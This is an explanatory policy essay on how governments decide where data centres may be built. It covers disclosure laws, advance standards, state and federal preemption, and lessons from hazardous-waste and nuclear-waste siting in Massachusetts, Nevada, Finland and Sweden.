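Lawmakers have been changing the process for deciding where data centres may go. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 47 data-centre measures that states had adopted in their 2026 sessions by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new regulations and nine cut back existing incentives. Hardly any of the state bills dealt with AI itself.

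Some of the new rules make developers tell residents sooner, others set standards before anyone applies, and a few move the vote to a higher level of government. The remaining option is to look for towns that will volunteer, which countries have tried for nuclear waste but hardly for data centres.

### Telling residents sooner

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) stops officials from telling the public what a developer has told them. AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development* reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed one. In Farmington, Minnesota, the public learned of a project only when the application reached the city council, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. In Boyce, Louisiana, NDAs covered a company's talks with several state and local officials (Hawkins 2026, *Tech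 companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*). The site was under construction by July 2026.

Developers say that confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps rivals from learning their plans. Some also cite insider-trading rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*, presumably because news of a large campus could move a company's share price. Landowners would probably ask for a higher price if they knew who was buying. These are fair reasons to withhold a company's name for a while, but weak ones for hiding how much water a campus would use.

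Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have proposed banning the agreements. By 21 August 2026 only Delaware's legislature had passed a ban, according to Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026). Other states adopted weaker rules. The table draws on the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026) and McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers.

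| State | What the rule does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware (bill passed June 2026) | Bars state agencies, counties and towns from signing NDAs that hide large projects | Covers only data centres of 100 megawatts or more |
| Oklahoma (law, May 2026) | Customers of 75 megawatts or more must notify the state regulator, the county and adjacent owners within 60 days of buying land | A developer can hold an option for years without buying |
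| Florida (law, May 2026) | Development agreements become public after 12 months | The council may have voted by then |
| Pennsylvania (governor's order, August 2026) | Bars NDAs between developers and state agencies, and orders a public map of proposed projects | Town and county officials can still sign |

Delaware's bill passed the state House 37 to 3, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). Florida legislators considered limits on NDAs but narrowed them before passing the law, according to Florida State University College of Law's *Data Centers and Infrastructure*.

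North Dakota's Senate rejected a ban on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) by 32 votes to 15 in September 2026. "Secrets destroy trust in government," said the sponsor, Tim Mathern (Beach, 2026, *Data center nondisclosure bill dies in North Dakota Senate vote*). An opponent replied that there was evidence of only one such agreement for a data centre in the state. Governor Kelly Armstrong objected that, under the ban, the state-owned Bank of North Dakota could promise confidentiality to a farm seeking a loan but not to an ethanol plant (News From The States, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*). He had also warned local officials about signing NDAs (KFGO, 2026). The state's association of counties called the agreements generally a bad idea but cautioned against a ban.

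Even where NDAs are banned, a developer can still file an application through a shell company whose name nobody recognises. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) summarises advice on spotting such applications from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which includes Cleveland. The signs include a vague description such as "technology park", a large parcel and heavy demand for power and water. A rule requiring applicants to name the eventual operator would be more direct, although some developers build before they have a tenant.

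Proposals on public data focus on power and water. The type of water figure matters because a town has to size its waterworks for the hottest days. A campus that used 60 million gallons a year, half of it during 60 hot days, would average about 164,000 gallons a day over the year but use 500,000 a day during the hot days. A California bill listed in Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) would make owners estimate their maximum daily and monthly water use under penalty of perjury. The governor vetoed an earlier water bill in 2025 but signed one ordering a study of electricity costs, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025).

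There is little evidence that early notice calms a dispute. Koyama and colleagues cite research suggesting that opposition may grow when people learn about a project late or distrust the protections offered. Miklian found 43 counties where local news covered a data-centre dispute before the project's recorded announcement. Opponents succeeded more often than average in those counties, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. If that result holds up, it shows that early notice helps residents win, not that it makes them content.

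That would explain why developers resist disclosure even though it could save them money. Suppose a developer spends $200,000 a month on a site worth $20 million to it, and the council refuses 30 per cent of secret projects after 18 months. If early notice brings refusals after four months instead, the developer loses $800,000 on each refused project rather than $3.6 million. But it gains overall only if early notice raises the chance of refusal by less than about four percentage points.

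Disclosure is therefore easier to justify as fairness to residents than as a way to reduce opposition or delay. It may reduce harm indirectly, since people can ask for quieter fans only before the design is final. Campaign groups and legislators of both parties support it. Business groups tend to object, and North Dakota's chamber of commerce testified against the bill there (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, 2026).

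### Standards before anyone applies

Some local governments use a moratorium to write standards for all later projects, and New York is trying this statewide. While permits are paused, the Department of Public Service must prepare a generic environmental impact statement, which studies a type of project instead of a single site. According to Foley & Lardner, the statement will cover data centres' effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, and the public will get a hearing. By May 2026 data centres and other very large users had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to the state's grid, with more than 8 gigawatts of that requested in 2025.

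A generic study can save time later because each project then needs to examine only what is specific to its site. It can't determine whether a neighbour's well will run dry. The governor's office expects the review to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. The order also does not affect local permits, and its 50-megawatt threshold gives developers a reason to propose 49-megawatt projects. The legislature's broader bill would also require 30 days' notice and an in-person hearing in the host community.

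Pennsylvania set its standards without pausing development. Its August order covers data centres above 25 megawatts. If developers agree to pay the full capital cost of the power plants and lines they need, conserve water, sign a community benefits agreement and hire locally, the state reviews their project in parallel with the local review. For any other project, the environmental agency won't start its review until every local approval is in place. Longmont, Colorado, capped data centres' energy use at 5 per cent of the regional grid's capacity.

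A data centre's noise limit strongly affects how wide a buffer it needs. Sound from a single small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If a data centre's equipment produces 70 decibels at 100 feet, the sound drops to 55 decibels, the night limit that developers offered in Prince William County, at about 560 feet, and to 45 decibels at about 1,800 feet. Lowering the limit by ten decibels therefore requires a buffer more than three times as wide, covering about ten times as much land. A large campus has equipment spread over many acres, so its noise fades more slowly close by. The usual decibel scale also gives little weight to low frequencies, so a site can meet its limit while neighbours still hear a hum.

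The best evidence for setting standards early comes from solar farms. *Implications of Zoning Ordinances for Rural Utility-Scale Solar Deployment* (2024), a study of six states in the Great Lakes region, cites cases in which local codes that failed to define solar power caused delays and raised costs. In its own modelling, zoning also shifted solar development from one place to another. Strict standards for data centres would probably shift their development too.

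California cities have adopted or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans on data centres since June 2026, according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026), whose headline says state regulations did not come fast enough. State standards might have prevented some of those bans, but residents who want no data centre would have pressed for a ban anyway.

Residents can also come to oppose a zone where building is allowed, as they did in Prince William County. The zone reduced delay for ten years but did not settle whether residents wanted more data centres beside them.

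Standards also need staff who can check them, and Prince William lacked such staff. Congressman Sam Liccardo's *New Bipartisan Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would give local governments independent technical advice with support from the Department of Energy. Rogers and colleagues suggest that Georgia could also limit data centres' water use during droughts and charge large users more per gallon as their consumption rises.

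Of all these rules, standards on noise, water and distance deal most directly with harm. They can also reduce delay, because developers know the terms before they buy land, though developers object when the limits are strict. Opponents also have reason to be cautious, because a written standard strengthens the legal position of any project that meets it. The supervisors in Upper Merion may face this problem. The solar evidence suggests that clear rules save time, but nobody has yet shown that they reduce opposition to data centres.

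### Moving the decision upward

A state that wants projects built faster can take the decision away from local governments. West Virginia did this in April 2025 for large data centres and microgrids (local power systems that can run separately from the main grid). Counties and cities can't apply their own zoning, noise or lighting rules to projects that the state certifies. As passed, the law gave the host county 30 per cent of the property tax from these projects and used 50 per cent to cut the state's income tax.

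The law soon had a test in Tucker County, a mountain area that depends on tourism. Fundamental Data proposed a gas plant for a data centre near the small towns of Davis and Thomas, and blacked out much of its air-permit application as confidential. Residents organised against the plant, but the county had no zoning vote on it. The state issued the air permit in August 2025. Removing the local decision saved the company some delay but did not persuade the neighbours.

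Few states have followed. The North Dakota Legislative Council found that legislatures have mostly left siting to existing local zoning. A 2026 South Dakota law bars the state from overriding local limits or bans on data centres. Pennsylvania's order also strengthens local control by withholding state permits until all local approvals are in place. McGuireWoods warns developers that this effectively gives communities a veto.

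Supporters of preemption often point to housing, where states have overridden local zoning with some success. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that this won't work for data centres because governors are now joining the crackdown. Housing shortages also affect people in every town, whereas few voters feel the lack of a data centre. But as with housing, a council's refusal may not reflect the views of the whole town. Homeowners with time to attend hearings have far more influence over local land use than other people, according to research that Miklian cites.

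Michigan uses a more moderate form of preemption for renewable energy. Under a law that took effect in November 2024, the developer of a solar farm of at least 50 megawatts or a wind farm of at least 100 can apply to the state commission if local rules are stricter than the state's, or if the local government refuses a project that meets the state's standards. Solar panels must stand at least 300 feet from a neighbour's home, and the noise there can't exceed 55 decibels. The host community receives $2,000 a megawatt.

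This arrangement gives towns a reason to write workable rules, because those that do keep the first decision. Even so, dozens of local governments sued over how the commission was applying the law. The law doesn't cover data centres, and the price it sets would look low to a town that can still refuse one. Saline Township got about $10,000 a megawatt when it was already losing its power to refuse.

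England has gone further. Its Planning Act of 2008 lets a government minister approve nationally significant projects, and since January 2026 data-centre developers have been able to ask to use this route. Inspectors have six months to examine an application and three to write a recommendation, and the minister then has three months to decide. Preparing the application often takes longer than these stages combined. The local council can submit a report on the project's effects but doesn't vote.

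Ministers had already been overruling councils on appeal. In 2025 the government approved a data centre at Iver, west of London, that Buckinghamshire Council had refused. Campaigners went to court, and early in 2026 the government conceded that it had made a mistake in granting permission. Fewer people can refuse a project under the national route, but opponents can still go to court over errors in the paperwork.

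Building on federal land is the most direct way to bypass a local council, because local zoning generally has little force there. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites for data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have decades of nuclear work behind them, so their neighbours may be as tolerant as those of the reactors now restarting. Building there displaces no homes, and the sites already have strong power lines. But developers still need air and water permits, and there are too few such sites to hold more than a small part of what the industry plans.

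These routes can reduce delay, so developers and national governments like them. They don't reduce harm unless the higher government sets stricter standards than the local one would have. They may increase opposition, as residents without a vote turn to the courts and state elections. In Box Elder County, Utah, two of the three commissioners who consented to the state authority's plan lost their seats.

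### The Massachusetts law that sited nothing

Massachusetts tried to combine state power with local bargaining. In 1980 its factories needed places to treat hazardous waste, and towns kept refusing to host them. That year's Hazardous Waste Facility Siting Act stopped a town from rezoning to exclude a plant once a developer had given notice of a proposal. In return, the developer had to negotiate a siting agreement with a local committee, covering safety measures and compensation. The state paid for the town to hire its own experts. If the talks failed, an arbitrator could settle the terms.

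Economists and planners admired the design, which seemed to give everyone a reason to reach a deal. The developer would get a site and the town enough money to make up for the risk. Developers made several proposals during the 1980s, but residents fought each one, and nobody ever built a plant under the law.

The law's main flaw was that it let towns negotiate compensation but gave them no clear right to refuse the plant. Signing an agreement meant accepting the plant, so a town's strongest available objection was to refuse to cooperate. Residents also worried about poisoned water and distrusted the companies, and money did little about either concern. The political scientist Kent Portney surveyed people in five Massachusetts communities and found that most opponents stayed opposed whatever compensation he described.

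Other causes may have contributed. Companies could send their waste to other states, so the shortage that justified the law was less urgent than it had seemed. Hazardous waste also frightens people more than servers do, and one state's failure doesn't prove that bargaining always fails. Still, the Massachusetts failure is a warning for Nebraska, which now requires data-centre owners to sign agreements with affected communities, and for Michigan, where bills would block permits until the local government signed one. A town that can refuse to sign effectively has a veto, but if somebody else can impose the terms, the state faces the same problem Massachusetts did.

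### The federal debate on local bans

President Trump wrote on 31 August 2026 that towns rejecting data centres would "end up being backwards and poor". His administration had already ordered faster federal permits, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had proposed loosening federal rules for data centres that supply their own power, but neither measure overrides a council's zoning vote.

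Reason's essay cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent. That law left councils in charge of where mobile-phone masts go, but they can't ban mobile service outright or refuse a mast because of fears about radio emissions. They must also decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons. A similar law for data centres would probably rule out flat bans and indefinite moratoria but allow noise limits.

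The case for overriding local refusals is weaker for data centres than it was for phone masts. A phone network needs a mast in or near every town, so one town's refusal leaves a gap in coverage. A data centre can serve that town from another state. Supporters rely instead on national security and competition with China, which justify building enough data centres somewhere in the country, but not in a particular town unless refusals become so common that companies run out of sites.

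Congress seems reluctant to override local decisions on data centres. *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, still firmly opposed a pause on development in November. But opposing a national pause doesn't require him to override local ones, and *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) reported that his own district is among the country's data-centre battlegrounds. Liccardo's bill, which has two Republican sponsors in the House, is based on the view that communities should decide for themselves.

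The courts may act on moratoria before Congress does. Developers who can't get a federal law can challenge a moratorium in court, and Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) reported in August that such lawsuits had begun.

### Yucca Mountain and the towns that could refuse

Consent-based siting means choosing a site only where the host community agrees and can withdraw its consent up to a stated point. Governments have used it most for nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for thousands of years and which few communities want nearby.

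The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the US Department of Energy to study and compare several sites for nuclear waste repositories. The first repository was expected to be in the West and a second, built later, probably in the East. Eastern states protested, costs rose, and in 1987 Congress ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, under a law Nevadans called the "Screw Nevada" bill.

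The state fought the project for more than 20 years with lawsuits and its control over water. In 2000 its state engineer refused the department a permanent water right. When President George W. Bush approved the site in 2002, Nevada's governor objected, as the 1982 act allowed, and Congress overrode him by simple majorities. The department applied for a licence in 2008. By then Nevada's Harry Reid led the Senate, and in 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application. The country had spent about $15 billion on the project. Nye County, where the mountain stands, had supported the repository for much of that time, so a vote limited to the nearest residents might have approved it.

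Swedes protested in the 1980s when the reactor owners' waste company, SKB, drilled test holes around the country. In 1992 SKB instead invited every municipality to consider a preliminary study. Two small northern towns, Storuman and Malå, agreed to studies and then rejected any further work in referendums in 1995 and 1997. SKB left both and turned mainly to areas that already had nuclear plants. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, over a site in Oskarshamn. Finland's reactor owners had started looking in 1983, and a 1987 law gave the host municipality an absolute right to refuse.

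| | Yucca Mountain | Olkiluoto, Finland | Forsmark, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search began | 1982 | 1983 | 1992, by open invitation |
| Who could refuse | Nevada, unless Congress overrode it | The municipality | The municipality, with a narrow exception for the government |
| Answer | No, in 2002 | Yes, in 2000 | Yes, in 2020 |
| Result | Government abandoned it in 2010 | Trial run, without spent fuel, in 2024 | Construction began in 2025 |

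The right to refuse probably made towns more willing to accept a study, because accepting one did not commit them to a repository. SKB's departure from Storuman and Malå showed other towns that refusal worked. A Swedish national fund, financed by the reactor owners, also paid for municipalities to hire their own experts and inform residents. Massachusetts had paid for experts too, but they could only help a town bargain.

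Sweden's approach to compensation was also unusual. SKB and the reactor owners agreed to invest up to 2 billion kronor in development in the two finalist municipalities, and three-quarters of it went to the one that did not get the repository. This made the money look less like payment for accepting waste.

Consent wasn't the only difference. Eurajoki, Finland's host municipality, had had reactors at Olkiluoto since the 1970s. Oskarshamn had also had reactors since the 1970s, and Forsmark since 1980. Many residents worked in the industry or knew people who did, while the towns without reactors that held referendums voted no. The Nordic cases are good evidence that projects can still be finished when towns have a right to refuse, but weaker evidence that this right would produce volunteers in places with no ties to the industry.

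Data centres may have no equivalent of the reactor town, because a reactor employs hundreds of people for decades, far more than a typical data centre. Familiarity also seems to work against the industry in northern Virginia, where residents have lived beside data centres for longer than almost anyone. Miklian cites research finding that New York residents worried about fracking were more likely to win a ban in towns where few landowners stood to earn money from gas leases. A community might be more willing to volunteer to host a data centre if most households gained, rather than a few land sellers.

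### Whether a company in a hurry could ask for volunteers

The Finnish process took 17 years from the start of the search to the municipality's consent, and the Swedish one took 28 years from the open invitation to consent. The nuclear waste could stay in cooling pools meanwhile. An AI company wants its servers running within two or three years and would reject a consent process that took nearly three.

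Much of that time went on studying rock, which a data centre doesn't need. A company could publish what it wants and what it would pay, approach several towns at once and promise to withdraw from any that voted no. Suppose each town takes nine months to decide and has a one in three chance of agreeing. If the company asked them one at a time, it would take an average of 27 months to get a yes. If it asked five at once, it would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one yes within nine months, which is faster than a typical rezoning in Maryland. The real chance would be lower because the towns' decisions would not be independent, as a refusal in one makes headlines in the next.

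Amazon came close to using volunteer sites in 2017, when it invited North American cities to compete for a second headquarters and received 238 proposals. Fourteen months later, it announced that it had chosen New York and northern Virginia. But the volunteers were mayors and governors, who had offered large tax breaks in private. Within three months of the announcement, opposition from local politicians and residents led Amazon to drop New York.

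A real volunteer process would need residents to vote before the company committed itself, and a date after which the town could no longer withdraw. It would also have to settle whose consent counts. A vote in the host town alone would leave out people like Southaven's residents and the farmers in the path of Maryland's power line.

Residents who want control have the most reason to favour volunteer siting. Developers would object to publishing their plans and losing bargaining power, and neighbouring towns might object to a deal they had no part in. But a company would benefit from learning of a refusal while it still held only options on the land. No large data-centre developer is known to have tried volunteer siting with a binding local vote, so how long it would take is unknown.
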